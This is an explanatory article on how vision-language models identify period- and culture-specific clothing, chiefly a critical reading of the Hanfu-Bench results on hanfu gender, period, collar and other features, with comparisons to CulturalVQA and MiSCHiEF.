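# How well vision-language models recognise clothing and other visual features specific to a culture and a period

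## Vision-language models and the garments they are asked to recognise

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images and text together, either to match one with the other or to answer questions in words. A user might show a VLM a photograph of a woman dressed in the style of China's Ming dynasty (1368–1644), in a long skirt that is flat at the front and pleated at the sides, and a jacket with a standing collar. The user could ask what colour the skirt is, whether the outfit suits a man or a woman, what the skirt (a mamian skirt) and the collar are called, which dynasty the style belongs to, whether it is Chinese or Korean, and what occasion it suits. Identifying the colour takes no knowledge of China, but giving the name, dynasty or occasion does, and models seem to be less accurate on such questions. In *Hanfu-Bench*, a test on Chinese historical dress, Zhou,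 Yu and colleagues (2025) found that all five models they tested were more accurate on gender than on collar or period.

### The garments and the dynasties

Hanfu ("Han clothing") is the historical dress of the Han Chinese, China's majority people, from at least the second millennium BC to the mid-17th century. A grassroots movement has revived it in this century, so many photographs of hanfu show new clothes in an old style. When Zhou and colleagues ask for the period of an outfit, they mean the period of its style. Their pictures come largely from online shops and television dramas.

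Hanbok is the traditional dress of Korea. The women's version is a short jacket, tied with a ribbon, over a full, high-waisted skirt. The Japanese kimono is a long, straight-seamed robe with a broad sash. Both have the cross collar found in much hanfu, in which the two front edges overlap diagonally and close on the wearer's right. A viewer therefore cannot tell the three traditions apart by the crossed front and has to look at the length of the jacket, the sash or the cut of the skirt.

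Two more garments come up often. The pibo is a long, light silk scarf that women draped over their robes, and Zhou and colleagues treat it as typical of the Tang dynasty. The mamian skirt, literally "horse face skirt", consists of two identical pieces of cloth that share a waistband and overlap at the front and back. Each piece has pleats in the middle and a flat panel at each end, but only two of the four flat panels show when someone wears the skirt. Zhou and colleagues call it the characteristic skirt of the Ming. But its prototypes go back to the Song dynasty, and Han women still wore it through the Qing and into the 1920s, so the skirt alone can narrow the range of possible dates but can't identify the dynasty.

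The dynasties run as follows. Some of the dates overlap because rival states held different parts of the country.

| Period | Dates | Answer option in Hanfu-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and Han | 221 BC–AD 220 | Yes |
| Wei and Jin | 220–420 | Yes |
| Northern and Southern dynasties | 420–589 | No |
| Sui | 581–618 | No |
| Tang | 618–907 | Yes |
| Five Dynasties | 907–960 | No |
| Song | 960–1279 | Yes |
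| Yuan | 1271–1368 | No |
| Ming | 1368–1644 | Yes |
| Qing | 1644–1912 | No |

The options are coarse, with Qin and Han together covering some 440 years. They also leave out the Qing, the later dynasty whose women's skirts a viewer could most easily mistake for Ming ones.

### Generic attributes and culture-specific features

A generic attribute, such as colour, is a feature that people describe in much the same words across cultures. A culture-specific feature, such as a type of collar or skirt, is one that people need knowledge of a particular culture to name or interpret. Benchmarks usually treat gender as generic, and Zhou and colleagues call it "non-cultural". The division is useful, but features in either category can partly belong in the other.

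A kilt is a knee-length pleated garment that wraps around the waist, so by shape alone it is a skirt. A viewer who assumes that skirts are for women will get its intended gender wrong unless they know that men traditionally wear kilts in Scotland. A sarong is harder to classify. Both men and women wear this length of cloth around the waist in much of Southeast Asia, and its pattern and the way it is folded and tied give clues to who wears it. If a picture shows only the cloth, the question "male or female?" may have no right answer. Gender is therefore generic only when the garment follows conventions the viewer already knows.

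The name "round collar" describes a shape that T-shirts also have. In hanfu, the term refers to a family of robes that Chinese dress adopted from non-Han neighbours and that is related to the Korean danryeong, the Japanese hō and the Vietnamese áo viên lĩnh. Anyone can see the collar's shape, but not everyone can tell which country the robe comes from or what rank or century it indicates.

Even colour can have a culture-specific meaning. In a Qing household the principal wife wore a red skirt and a secondary wife had to wear green. A model can recognise that a skirt is red without knowing this custom, but needs to know it to infer the wearer's marital status from the colour.

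It is probably better to sort questions than features, according to how much of the answer a viewer could get from shape and colour alone. The collar question in Hanfu-Bench has six possible values, most of which (straight, round, square, standing) name a shape in both Chinese and English. But the name "tan collar", for a low U-shaped neckline from the sixth century or later, does not tell an English reader what the shape is. A model could therefore do decently on the collar question by recognising shapes and still lack most of the vocabulary.

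### How a contrastive model matches an image with a text

The simplest VLMs do nothing but match. The best-known of these contrastive models is CLIP, the subject of *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). It has two halves, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the two lists have the same length, so that one can compare them directly. The measure is cosine similarity:

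similarity = (I · T) / (|I| × |T|)

Here I is the image's embedding and T is the text's. The result is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

CLIP's developers collected 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. At each training step, the model receives a batch of 32,768 images with their texts, which makes more than a billion possible pairings, of which 32,768 are real. Training raises the similarity between the image and text in each real pair and lowers it in all the others. Nobody gives the model definitions of features such as collars, so it can connect the words "mamian skirt" with a flat front panel only to the extent that captions in its training data do. This is one reason why the make-up of those data matters so much.

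To classify a new photograph, a user lists candidate answers ("a mamian skirt", "a kilt", "a sarong"), embeds each with the text encoder, and picks the one most similar to the image. CLIP can also turn the similarities into probabilities by multiplying them by a learned factor, which its developers capped at 100, and then normalising. At that cap, a candidate that leads another by only 0.03 in similarity is about twenty times as probable. The probabilities are relative to the list, so if the right name is missing, a wrong one still ranks first, possibly with a high probability.

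The same method can be used for dates. In *A Matter of Time*, Tekaya, Waldner and Zeppelzauer (2025) filled the sentence "Was introduced in the year y" with every year in a range, embedded each version, and chose the year whose sentence embedding was closest to the picture's. Their objects dated from 1715 to 2024 and included cars, mobile phones and ships, but no clothing. For hanfu, the names of dynasties would replace the years. The method treats each candidate separately, so it does not require the model to encode that the Song came after the Tang.

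### How a generative model answers in words

A generative VLM uses a language model to write its answer. An encoder first cuts the image into small square patches; Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, gives 16 by 16 pixels as an example. The encoder turns each patch into a vector and lets the vectors influence one another, so that the one for a piece of collar also reflects the jacket around it. A connecting layer then converts these vectors to the size that the language model uses for words. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the model LLaVA, used a single matrix for this and took the image features from CLIP. The language model then processes the image and question as one sequence and produces the answer piece by piece. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same step in Qwen2.5-VL, one of the models in Hanfu-Bench, where the patch vectors go into the language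 model's input like the embedding of any other token.

Later models add to this basic design without changing it. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), that model groups the features of four neighbouring patches before passing them on. In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2025) kept this compression and added a second route, which sends features from three different depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. The team first trained only the connecting layer, on about 67 billion tokens of captions and similar material, and then trained the whole model together.

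How much detail a model can pick up in a garment depends partly on the resolution at which it processes the image. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained their models on images of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 14 by 14, which gives 256 vectors per image, and later doubled the resolution to get 1,024. If a standing adult fills the height of the picture, one patch covers roughly 11 centimetres at the lower resolution and 5 at the higher. A skirt takes up dozens of patches at either resolution, but a collar edge takes up only a few. Resolution differs between models and sometimes within one. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives five possible limits on the number of image tokens, from 70 to 1,120. At 70, the whole outfit has to fit into roughly an eight-by-eight grid. A wrong answer about a lapel can therefore result from a low resolution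 setting rather than a gap in what the model has learned about lapels, so a fair test would have to state the setting.

Most current models still use an encoder pretrained for image recognition or for matching images with text. Moonshot's Kimi K3 instead has an encoder trained from scratch together with the language model, and some models have no separate encoder. Brown and colleagues compared these designs using the same data sources and the same total amount of computation. Models with an encoder trained from scratch did as well as those with a pretrained one, but models without an encoder did worse on visual questions, especially those that involved reading text and charts. The 16 benchmarks were general, so we don't know whether the ranking would hold for sleeves and collars.

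A model with this architecture can fail to recognise a mamian skirt in two ways. The image vectors may not represent the skirt's flat panel clearly enough. Or they may represent it, and the language model may have learned plenty about Ming skirts from text, but the model may not connect the two. Researchers use the term "grounding" for this connection between a word or fact and what is visible in the image.

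### Questions about one image and about four

Most of the evidence on dress comes from visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers questions about pictures, often by multiple choice. Hanfu-Bench follows this typical format, with questions about eight features: the type of outfit (traditional, improved or only containing Han elements), gender, period, sleeve, collar, lapel, lower garment and outer garment. Zhou and colleagues generated the questions from templates, each with one correct option and no duplicate options.

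A single-image question shows one outfit and lists several possible answers. For example, the model might have to pick the period the style belongs to from options that include Tang, Song and Ming. Choosing "Ming" from a list is easier than naming the period without options, as a museum visitor's open question would require.

A multi-image question instead offers four pictures as the options and asks, for example, which one shows a pibo or which one does not come from the Ming. Some of these questions also require knowing the order of the dynasties. To find the one outfit from after the Tang, a model has to identify the period of all four outfits and know that the Song and the Ming came later. Others require less knowledge than they appear to. One template asks which picture has a neckline unlike the others, and a model can answer that by comparing shapes, without knowing any Chinese terms.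 Scores on multi-image questions may therefore reflect how well a model compares pictures rather than how much it knows about dress.

### Correcting for guesswork

The number of options differs too, and raw percentages hide this. Gender has two values in Hanfu-Bench, so a single-image gender question has two options and a coin toss scores 50 percent. Type and lapel have three values each, so guessing there gets at least a third. In the multi-image format there are always four pictures, and guessing scores 25 percent on gender as on everything else. Chance-corrected accuracy puts such scores on one scale:

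corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 1. A score below chance comes out negative.

The formula follows from a simple picture of the test-taker. Say a model can answer a share s of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected accuracy is s + (1 − s) × chance, and solving for s gives the formula. Now compare 90 percent on questions with two options and 70 percent on questions with four:

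(0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80

(0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60

Correcting for guessing brings a score of 90 percent with two options and a score of 70 percent with four closer together in one sense. The raw error rates are 10 and 30 percent, a ratio of one to three, while the corrected scores fall short of perfect by 0.20 and 0.40, a ratio of one to two. The difference between the scores remains 20 points, because lucky guesses add ten points to each. The correction has more effect at other values. A score of 80 percent with two options corrects to 0.60, the same as 70 percent with four, so the apparent ten-point advantage on the easier-looking question disappears.

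The formula rests on a crude model and can produce scores that are too high. Someone who can rule out two of four dynasties and then tosses a coin will average 50 percent, or 0.33 after correction, without being sure of any answer. For gender, an uneven distribution of right answers is a bigger problem. If 70 percent of the outfits in a test were women's, a model that always answered "female" would get a corrected score of 0.40 without looking at the pictures. A better baseline for such a test is the share of the most common answer, and calculating it requires the distribution of right answers as well as the number of options.

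## Generic and culture-specific attributes in the Hanfu-Bench test

Most of the evidence that models do better on gender than on period or collar comes from Hanfu-Bench. Zhou and colleagues posted it in June 2025 and presented it that November at EMNLP, a large conference on language technology. It consists of multiple-choice questions about photographs, plus a task in which models turn old outfits into modern designs.

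### How the outfits got their labels

Zhou and colleagues began with 902 outfits from product photographs in seven shops on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, screenshots from seven television dramas, and pictures from members of a university hanfu club. They removed duplicates, text, bystanders and backgrounds so that a model could not get the answer from a shop's banner or a palace wall. After a further check for clarity, 496 outfits and 1,192 images remained.

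Four of the nine labellers were co-authors of the paper, and the other five came from a hanfu club. Three people labelled each outfit, choosing values from fixed lists or answering "unsure". A feature was recorded as "unsure" unless all three agreed on its value.

This strict rule makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also makes the test easier than real life, because it excludes questions about any feature the annotators disagreed on. It seems to have removed many questions about period. The single-image part has 485 gender questions, nearly one for each outfit, but only 138 period questions. This is partly because the annotators gave a period only to outfits they considered traditional. But Zhou and colleagues also print five sample records with the dataset, and two of the three traditional outfits among them have "unsure" as their period, while all five outfits have a gender. The period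 scores therefore come from outfits whose period three enthusiasts found clear, and a random hanfu photograph would probably be harder to date.

Each attribute has between two possible values, for gender, and six, for sleeve, collar and outer garment. Some of the terms refer to features that anyone can see. A *da jin* lapel crosses the chest and closes at the side, the two edges of a *dui jin* meet down the middle, and a *rao jin* wraps around the body. The lower garments are trousers, the mamian skirt, a pleated skirt and a skirt made of joined panels. The outer garments include a "cloud collar" that covers the shoulders, a sleeveless *bijia*, a half-sleeved *banbi* and the pibo.

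### What the period label records

In Hanfu-Bench, the label "Tang" reflects how three present-day enthusiasts judged an outfit's style, not the garment's age. The annotation guide allows modern patterns on outfits that count as traditional, so a skirt made in 2023 with a modern print could be labelled "Ming" if it had the right cut.

How closely such clothes resemble what people wore in the Tang depends on who made them. *Revival of a long-gone dress code* (Li, 2026) describes hanfu that a research institute in Xi'an modelled on eight Tang figurines of musicians and dancers. One designer studies bronze ware for the Qin and Han, so the ornament on a "Qin and Han" outfit may come from a metal vessel rather than from cloth. The South China Morning Post warned in a 2023 feature that newcomers find it hard to tell cheap knockoffs from designs based on research. Enthusiasts have compiled a list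 of words, including "ancient costume", that help people identify knockoffs online.

Even the names of garment parts are not entirely settled. The Chinese-language paper *汉服团标中服饰部位的定义与现代广泛流行的汉服款式差异* describes differences between an industry standard for hanfu terms and the styles common on the market. It also describes differences between the standard's definitions and how people wore the clothes historically.

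The costumes in the seven dramas reflect a wardrobe department's idea of the period. Three of the dramas are set in the Tang, two in the Song, one in the Qin and one in the Ming. None is set in the Wei and Jin, so outfits with that label presumably come from the shops or the club.

The period score is better evidence that a model knows the conventions of the hanfu revival than that it can date old clothes. Textiles from tombs are often faded, incomplete and flat, unlike a new outfit on a shop's fashion model. A vision-language model's answer could also be historically correct but disagree with the label.

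### Scores on single pictures

The five models all date from 2024 or early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o and ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-vision are closed models, available only through those companies. The other three have downloadable weights. Zhou and colleagues tried five Chinese prompts and reported each model's accuracy with its best one, which makes all the scores slightly high. The figures below are percentages, and the last row leaves out the gender questions.

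| Feature | Questions | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5 | GPT-4o | Doubao-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 485 | 90.3 | 88.2 | 94.2 | 96.5 | 94.0 |
| Type of outfit | 217 | 70.5 | 74.7 | 78.3 | 74.7 | 79.7 |
| Period | 138 | 44.9 | 42.8 | 44.9 | 73.2 | 76.8 |
| Sleeve | 121 | 51.2 | 63.6 | 66.1 | 70.2 | 67.8 |
| Lapel | 291 | 66.0 | 40.9 | 78.0 | 61.2 | 82.5 |
| Collar | 183 | 49.7 | 53.6 | 55.7 | 59.0 | 71.0 |
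| Lower garment | 169 | 68.0 | 41.4 | 43.8 | 88.8 | 92.9 |
| Outer garment | 117 | 49.6 | 36.8 | 49.6 | 72.6 | 61.5 |
| All | 1,721 | 68.0 | 61.4 | 71.5 | 77.7 | 82.3 |
| All except gender | 1,236 | 59.3 | 50.8 | 62.5 | 70.3 | 77.7 |

Every model scored highest on gender. GPT-4o scored 96.5 percent on gender, 73.2 on period and 59.0 on collar. InternVL2.5 scored 49 points lower on period than on gender. Because there were only 138 period questions, chance could move GPT-4o's period score by about seven points either way, but that is much less than the 23-point gap between its gender and period scores.

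The culture-specific features vary in difficulty. On lower garments, GPT-4o scored 88.8 and Doubao scored 92.9, which was barely below Doubao's score on gender. GPT-4o scored 30 points lower on collars than on lower garments, a larger gap than the one between gender and period. The difficult features also differ by model. InternVL2.5 beat GPT-4o by 17 points on lapels but trailed it by 45 on lower garments. A single score for "cultural knowledge" would hide most of these differences.

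The overall score has a different problem. Gender makes up 485 of the 1,721 questions, or 28 percent, so it counts for three and a half times as much as period. GPT-4o answered 1,337 questions correctly, 468 of them about gender. Without those:

(1,337 − 468) / (1,721 − 485) = 869 / 1,236 = 70.3 percent

That is seven points below the headline figure of 77.7. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score drops in the same way by almost 11 points, to just over 50, and Doubao's drops by fewer than five.

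### Whether the gap comes from cultural knowledge

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models handle "non-cultural attributes, such as Gender" better than culturally significant features that vary with time and place. This describes the scores correctly, but extending it to what the models have learned requires several further assumptions.

The questions differ in how many options they offer, so guessing helps more on some than on others. A gender question about a single picture has two options, and a period question probably has four, since the prompt asks for a letter from A to D. Correcting for guessing gives GPT-4o 0.93 on gender and 0.64 on period, which widens the gap from 23 points to 29. The correction also changes the order of the lowest scores. The lapel question has at most three options, and after correction GPT-4o scores lower on it (0.42) than on collars (0.45).

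The distribution of correct answers is a bigger problem. Zhou and colleagues chart the distribution of labels but give no baseline for a model that always picks the most common one. Only one of the seven shops has "menswear" in its name, so women's outfits may well be in the majority. If they made up 80 percent, GPT-4o would get 0.82 against that baseline and MiniCPM-V 2.6 only 0.52. At 90 percent, MiniCPM-V 2.6 would get 0.03, and we would learn almost nothing from its high score on gender.

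There is indirect evidence that uneven answers inflate the single-image scores in general. For a comparison with humans, Zhou and colleagues also drew a smaller set of 160 questions in each format, with 20 per feature and a balanced mix of right answers. If balance made no difference, a model's score on this set should be close to the plain average of its eight feature scores. For questions about four pictures it is, to within three points for every model. For questions about one picture, all five models fall short, by 7 to 13 points:

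| Model | Average of the eight single-image scores | Score on the balanced single-image set |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 61.3 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.2 | 48.3 |
| InternVL2.5 | 63.8 | 50.6 |
| GPT-4o | 74.5 | 66.3 |
| Doubao-1.5 | 78.3 | 70.0 |

This is what one would expect if the models favour common labels, which helps when the answer is a word such as "female" or "Ming" but not when it is one of four pictures. It isn't proof, because all five models answered the same 160 questions, and an unluckily hard selection would lower all their scores. Zhou and colleagues also don't state whether they again used each model's best prompt. They report only totals for the balanced set, so there is no separate score for its 20 gender questions, which would be the fairest test of gender on single pictures.

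### The same features with four pictures

The multi-image questions avoid both problems, because every feature has the same number of options and a model's tendency to answer "female" doesn't determine which picture it chooses.

| Feature | Questions | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5 | GPT-4o | Doubao-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 642 | 59.0 | 89.3 | 73.1 | 94.1 | 95.0 |
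| Type of outfit | 288 | 21.5 | 38.2 | 32.6 | 54.9 | 46.7 |
| Period | 374 | 23.0 | 46.3 | 34.5 | 63.1 | 83.7 |
| Sleeve | 159 | 25.8 | 34.6 | 19.5 | 59.7 | 100.0 |
| Lapel | 385 | 18.7 | 32.2 | 29.4 | 47.5 | 62.4 |
| Collar | 240 | 26.7 | 52.1 | 33.3 | 67.5 | 70.5 |
| Lower garment | 224 | 34.4 | 54.0 | 38.4 | 75.9 | 74.9 |
| Outer garment | 153 | 34.0 | 52.3 | 37.9 | 69.3 | 71.7 |
| All | 2,465 | 33.8 | 55.2 | 43.0 | 69.5 | 76.0 |

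Doubao's eight scores don't match its reported total. Weighted by the number of questions, they average 77.2, not the 76.0 that Zhou and colleagues report. The same calculation exactly reproduces the reported totals for the other four models here and for all five on single pictures. Doubao's perfect score on sleeves looks suspicious, since it got only 67.8 on sleeves in single pictures, and a sleeve score of about 81 would give the reported total. But the problem may not be limited to that score, because the other seven don't correspond to whole numbers of right answers (46.72 percent of 288 questions is 134.6). Perhaps Doubao left some questions unanswered and the percentages cover only the rest. Its lead over GPT-4o is probably real, since it also scored higher on the balanced questions, but its individual scores may be unreliable.

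GPT-4o's scores are consistent with one another. The model scored 94.1 on gender, 63.1 on period and 47.5 on lapels, or 0.92, 0.51 and 0.30 after correction for guessing. Neither the number of options nor the share of women's outfits can explain the gap in this format, so these scores are the best evidence in the benchmark that gender was easier for these models to recognise.

MiniCPM-V 2.6 is a more extreme case. On the 1,823 questions that were not about gender, it got 454 right, or 24.9 percent, which is no better than picking at random. It apparently could not handle four pictures at once, except to some extent when the question was about gender. Ignorance of hanfu does not explain the result, because it got 68 percent on lower garments when it saw one picture at a time.

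Gender questions also still have a structural advantage in this format. Gender has two values and only one picture can be right, so a gender question has to show three outfits for one gender and one for the other. The right answer is always the odd one out, so a model could get full marks while ignoring whether the question asks for men's clothes, women's clothes or the picture that differs. Looking for the odd one out doesn't help with a period question such as "Which of these is Ming?", where the alternatives might be a Tang, a Song and a Han outfit. Some period questions do resemble the gender ones, such as "Which of these is not Tang?", which always comes with three Tang outfits and one other. Comparing gender questions with only those period questions would be fairer, and quite easy because Zhou and colleagues record each question's template in their data.

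### Faces, hair and the lack of other generic attributes

A model may not need the clothes to answer a question about gender. Zhou and colleagues removed backgrounds and bystanders, but they don't mention covering faces or hair, and a beard or hairstyle may be enough in a photograph of someone wearing the outfit. When they left the backgrounds in, accuracy rose for all five models, most of all for gender and type of outfit. A background contains no information about the cut of a robe, so the models were presumably using other cues. Another possible explanation is that models trained on ordinary photographs do worse on figures cut out of their surroundings. For some models, the backgrounds lowered accuracy on other features.

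The correct answer to the gender question is the gender the clothing typically suits, which may differ from the wearer's. Some young women, for example, adapt the style by wearing male-inspired hanfu, according to the South China Morning Post. A model that judges by the face would get pictures of women in such clothing wrong, so testing it on a set of these pictures would show whether it relies on the face or the clothing. Masking the faces could show this too. Hair and make-up can also hint at a period, so it would make sense to run the masked version for every feature and see which scores fall.

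A bigger limitation is probably that gender is the only attribute the test counts as non-cultural. The gap between gender and the other seven attributes can't establish that generic attributes are easier in general. It may be specific to gender, which people constantly mention when they describe photographs of other people. Questions about colour, buttons or whether a garment reaches the ankle would serve as controls, but Hanfu-Bench has none. If GPT-4o did as well on them as on gender, the argument from cultural knowledge would be much stronger. If it scored 60 percent on buttons, some of its trouble with collars would have nothing to do with culture. The lapel result gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, because anyone can see whether two edges overlap or meet in the middle.

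The scores support a narrower conclusion than the one Zhou and colleagues draw. Models from 2024 and early 2025 were much better at telling men's hanfu from women's than at recognising its period or collar form, with an exception for lower garments in the two closed models.

### How people did on the same questions

Six people answered the balanced questions, three who knew hanfu and three who didn't. Their average scores stand beside those of the models here:

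| | One picture | Four pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 77.5 | 83.5 |
| Non-experts | 57.9 | 64.6 |
| Doubao-1.5 | 70.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4o | 66.3 | 66.7 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 52.5 | 27.5 |
| InternVL2.5 | 50.6 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.3 | 48.1 |

Both closed models did better than the non-experts and worse than the experts, and all three open models did worse than the non-experts. GPT-4o answered about 13 more questions out of 160 correctly than the non-experts with single pictures, and about three more with four pictures. In their abstract, Zhou and colleagues call the closed models comparable to non-experts, which seems fair. One passage in the body of the paper reverses the result, placing the open models ahead of the non-experts and the closed models behind them. The table contradicts this, so the words "open" and "closed" were presumably swapped.

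The acknowledgements suggest that the three experts did not make the labels, and on single pictures they disagreed with them more than a fifth of the time. Some of those answers will be mistakes. But the annotators labelled whole outfits, often with photographs from several angles, while each test question shows one photograph, in which a sleeve or lapel may be out of sight. A perfect score may therefore not be achievable, and the experts' 77.5 is perhaps a more sensible target than 100, though a rough one because it comes from only three people.

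The gender comparison would be easier to interpret if Zhou and colleagues had broken the human scores down by feature. If the non-experts got all 20 single-image gender questions right, they averaged 52 percent on everything else. That gap would be similar to GPT-4o's. The pattern in both people and models would then reflect which facts about hanfu are common knowledge, rather than a weakness specific to VLMs.

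The people also scored six or seven points higher with four pictures than with one. In interviews they said they compared the pictures and reasoned from the differences. They also learned about hanfu as they went and used earlier questions to answer later ones. Their scores therefore include some learning during the test, which the models could not do because each prompt contained a single question.

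Zhou and colleagues sharply contrast the human improvement with the models' results, and on the full set of questions all five models do get worse when given four pictures. On the balanced set, only MiniCPM-V 2.6 and InternVL2.5 get worse, while GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B stay level and Doubao gains more than four points. Much of the contrast for the closed models may therefore come from uneven answers and shorter lists of options, which make the single-image questions in the full set easier than they look.

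### Language and prompts

The main results all come from Chinese prompts. When Zhou and colleagues translated the instructions and questions into English, all five models did worse on single pictures, but MiniCPM-V 2.6 and Doubao improved slightly on sets of four. They attribute the difference to specialist terms, which appear in both the question and the answer options when there is one picture, but only in the question when there are four. That seems plausible, because many of the English terms are Chinese words in Latin letters, so a model that knows what 垂胡袖 looks like still has to recognise "Chuihu sleeves" as the same thing. Someone who asks about hanfu in English would probably get somewhat worse answers than the main results indicate.

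Asking the models for step-by-step reasoning, or for a reason along with the answer, did not significantly improve their performance. This result may not apply to newer models, because many of them are specifically trained to reason before they answer and none of the five tested here was.

Accuracy depended partly on how the prompt described the model's role. All five Chinese prompts give the model the role of an expert, with small variations in wording. One specifies an expert on traditional clothing and its modern adaptations. It lowered overall accuracy on single pictures, with a marked drop on type of outfit. Two of the three possible types are modernised, so the mention of modern adaptations may have led the models to choose the wrong one. A difference of a few points between two models on single pictures could therefore be due to the prompt's wording. Scores on four-picture questions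 varied less from prompt to prompt.

### No scores for newer models

There appear to be no published Hanfu-Bench scores for any model released in 2026, although *CultureMINE* (2026), which deals with the cultural abilities of language systems, and *ChinaHeritaQA* (2026), a set of visual questions about World Heritage sites in China, both cite the benchmark. The figures above are for models that are between one and a half and more than two years old, which is a long time in this field. Current models probably do better, but nobody seems to have measured by how much, or whether they now identify period and collar as accurately as gender.

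A rerun could give scores that are too high. Zhou and colleagues warned that their models might have seen some of the shop and drama pictures in training, and newer models might also have seen the questions and answers. The dataset has been online since 2025, behind a form that asks for contact details, and its licence forbids training on it, but these measures would do little to keep a copy posted elsewhere out of training data. The cleaner option would be to photograph new outfits, have three enthusiasts label them under the same rules, and put the old and new questions to the same model.

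## Telling the dress of one region from that of another

Zhou and colleagues showed their models only hanfu and outfits derived from it, so Hanfu-Bench can't be used to check whether a model would mistake Chinese dress for Korean. Tests that cover several countries can, at least in principle, but most of them also include questions about food, festivals and buildings, and few give a separate score for clothing.

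### Three kinds of error

The mildest error is a generic description. In *Zero-Shot Captioning for Cultural Heritage* (2026), one model captioned a picture of Balinese temple attire "A woman in traditional dress", which is accurate but would also describe a woman in a kimono.

Cultural conflation means mistaking one culture's object for another's, such as a hanbok for a kimono. "Kimono" is a more specific answer than "traditional dress", but it is wrong.

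A model can also get the country right but the ethnic group, region or occasion wrong. It might recognise an outfit as Nigerian but attribute Yoruba dress to the Igbo, or recognise a hanbok without recognising that it is for mourning.

*Lost in Translation*, a position paper by Lee, Song and colleagues for a 2025 computer-vision workshop, sorts errors about hanbok in a similar way. Its "terminology misidentification" covers generic words, such as "ribbon" for the *goreum* that ties the jacket. "Cultural conflation" means the same as it does here, and "contextual misunderstanding" covers mistakes about the social or historical setting, such as describing mourning dress as suitable for a celebration. The paper has no category for the wrong ethnic group or region, perhaps because it deals only with Korea. It also gives accuracy figures for four models, but the table's caption calls the figures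 hypothetical, so they are not evidence of how often models make these errors.

A test should report generic answers as well as conflations, because a model can avoid conflating two cultures' dress by being vague. Suppose one model answers "traditional Asian dress" for each of 100 hanbok photographs, while another answers "hanbok" for 70 and "kimono" for 30. The second model is more useful, even though it conflates two cultures 30 times and the first never does. Multiple-choice tests usually can't record generic answers, because all their options are specific.

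### The clothing questions in CulturalVQA

*Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (Awal, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) introduced CulturalVQA, an early test across countries. It has 2,378 questions about 11 countries: Brazil, Canada, China, Ethiopia, Germany, India, Iran, Nigeria, Rwanda, Turkey and the United States. People familiar with each country wrote the questions, which were meant to be easy for others from that country and hard for outsiders. The questions are open-ended and cover food, drink, clothing, rituals and traditions. GPT-4 graded the models' answers, and its grades matched a human's for 79 percent of GPT-4o's answers and 73 percent of Gemini's.

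According to the paper's introduction, closed models did worse on clothing, food and drink than on rituals and traditions. GPT-4o, the best model overall, scored about 63 percent on rituals and 55 percent on clothing. But the abstract lists clothing among the stronger facets, probably because the facets rank differently for different models. Clothing was the best facet for InternVL 1.5, the strongest open model. The clothing questions don't seem to have been harder than the others. When Awal and colleagues graded people against each other's answers, they scored 72.7 percent on clothing and between 71 and 75 percent on everything else.

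Clothing was also the smallest facet, with at most about 220 questions, so chance could move GPT-4o's clothing score by some seven points either way. Awal and colleagues nevertheless divided the clothing questions by what they ask about. The percentages are:

| Subject of the clothing question | GPT-4o | InternVL 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Name or type | 60.2 | 51.6 |
| Region | 77.3 | 72.7 |
| Associated customs | 40.0 | 57.7 |
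| Other | 52.9 | 50.0 |

The region questions, such as which Indian state a style of dress is most popular in, apparently went best, but those two scores would fit 17 and 16 right answers out of only 22. GPT-4o named garments more reliably than it answered questions about their customs, as one would expect of a model that often gets the country right and the occasion wrong. InternVL showed the opposite pattern and scored almost 18 points higher than GPT-4o on customs, so models of that time were not generally weaker on customs than on naming garments.

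GPT-4o, the best closed model, answered 53 of the 94 questions about Ethiopia correctly (56.38 percent), and InternVL, the best open model, answered 25 (26.60 percent). This gap of 29.78 percentage points is the most striking figure in the paper, but it covers all five facets, not just clothing. If the clothing questions were spread evenly across countries, no more than nine of the 94 were about Ethiopian dress.

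GPT-4o scored lowest on Nigeria (43 percent) and Rwanda (46 percent) and highest on Brazil (76 percent). It did slightly better on India than on the United States. Africa was difficult for it, but its scores don't divide neatly into Western and non-Western countries.

### Captions that differ in one term

*MiSCHiEF* (Banerjee, Madi and colleagues, 2026) tests for conflation more directly, by presenting a model with two cultures at once. It uses 279 pairs of captions that are identical except for the cultural term. One caption might describe a person in kente, a patterned cloth from Ghana, and the other the same person in a poncho, a South American cloak. Each caption has its own image, and the two images differ as little as possible.

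The models had to choose the right image for a caption, choose the right caption for an image, answer yes or no to whether a caption fits an image, or match two captions with two images. The results below are percentages for three of the five models. The yes-or-no scores are averaged over the two cultures in each pair.

| Task | GPT-4o | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the image for a caption | 93.2 | 82.8 | 62.7 |
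| Choose the caption for an image | 86.2 | 79.9 | 87.5 |
| Accept a right caption | 79.7 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Reject a wrong caption | 84.5 | 49.8 | 62.5 |
| Match two captions with two images | 57.5 | 57.7 | 47.3 |

The yes-or-no scores show most directly whether models confuse one region's dress with another's. Phi-3.5 accepted nearly every right caption, but also half of the wrong ones. A fourth model, LLaVA-Next-Video, accepted every caption, right or wrong. A "yes" from such a model is very weak evidence that a garment is, for example, a kimono rather than a hanbok. GPT-4o was much more balanced between accepting right captions and rejecting wrong ones.

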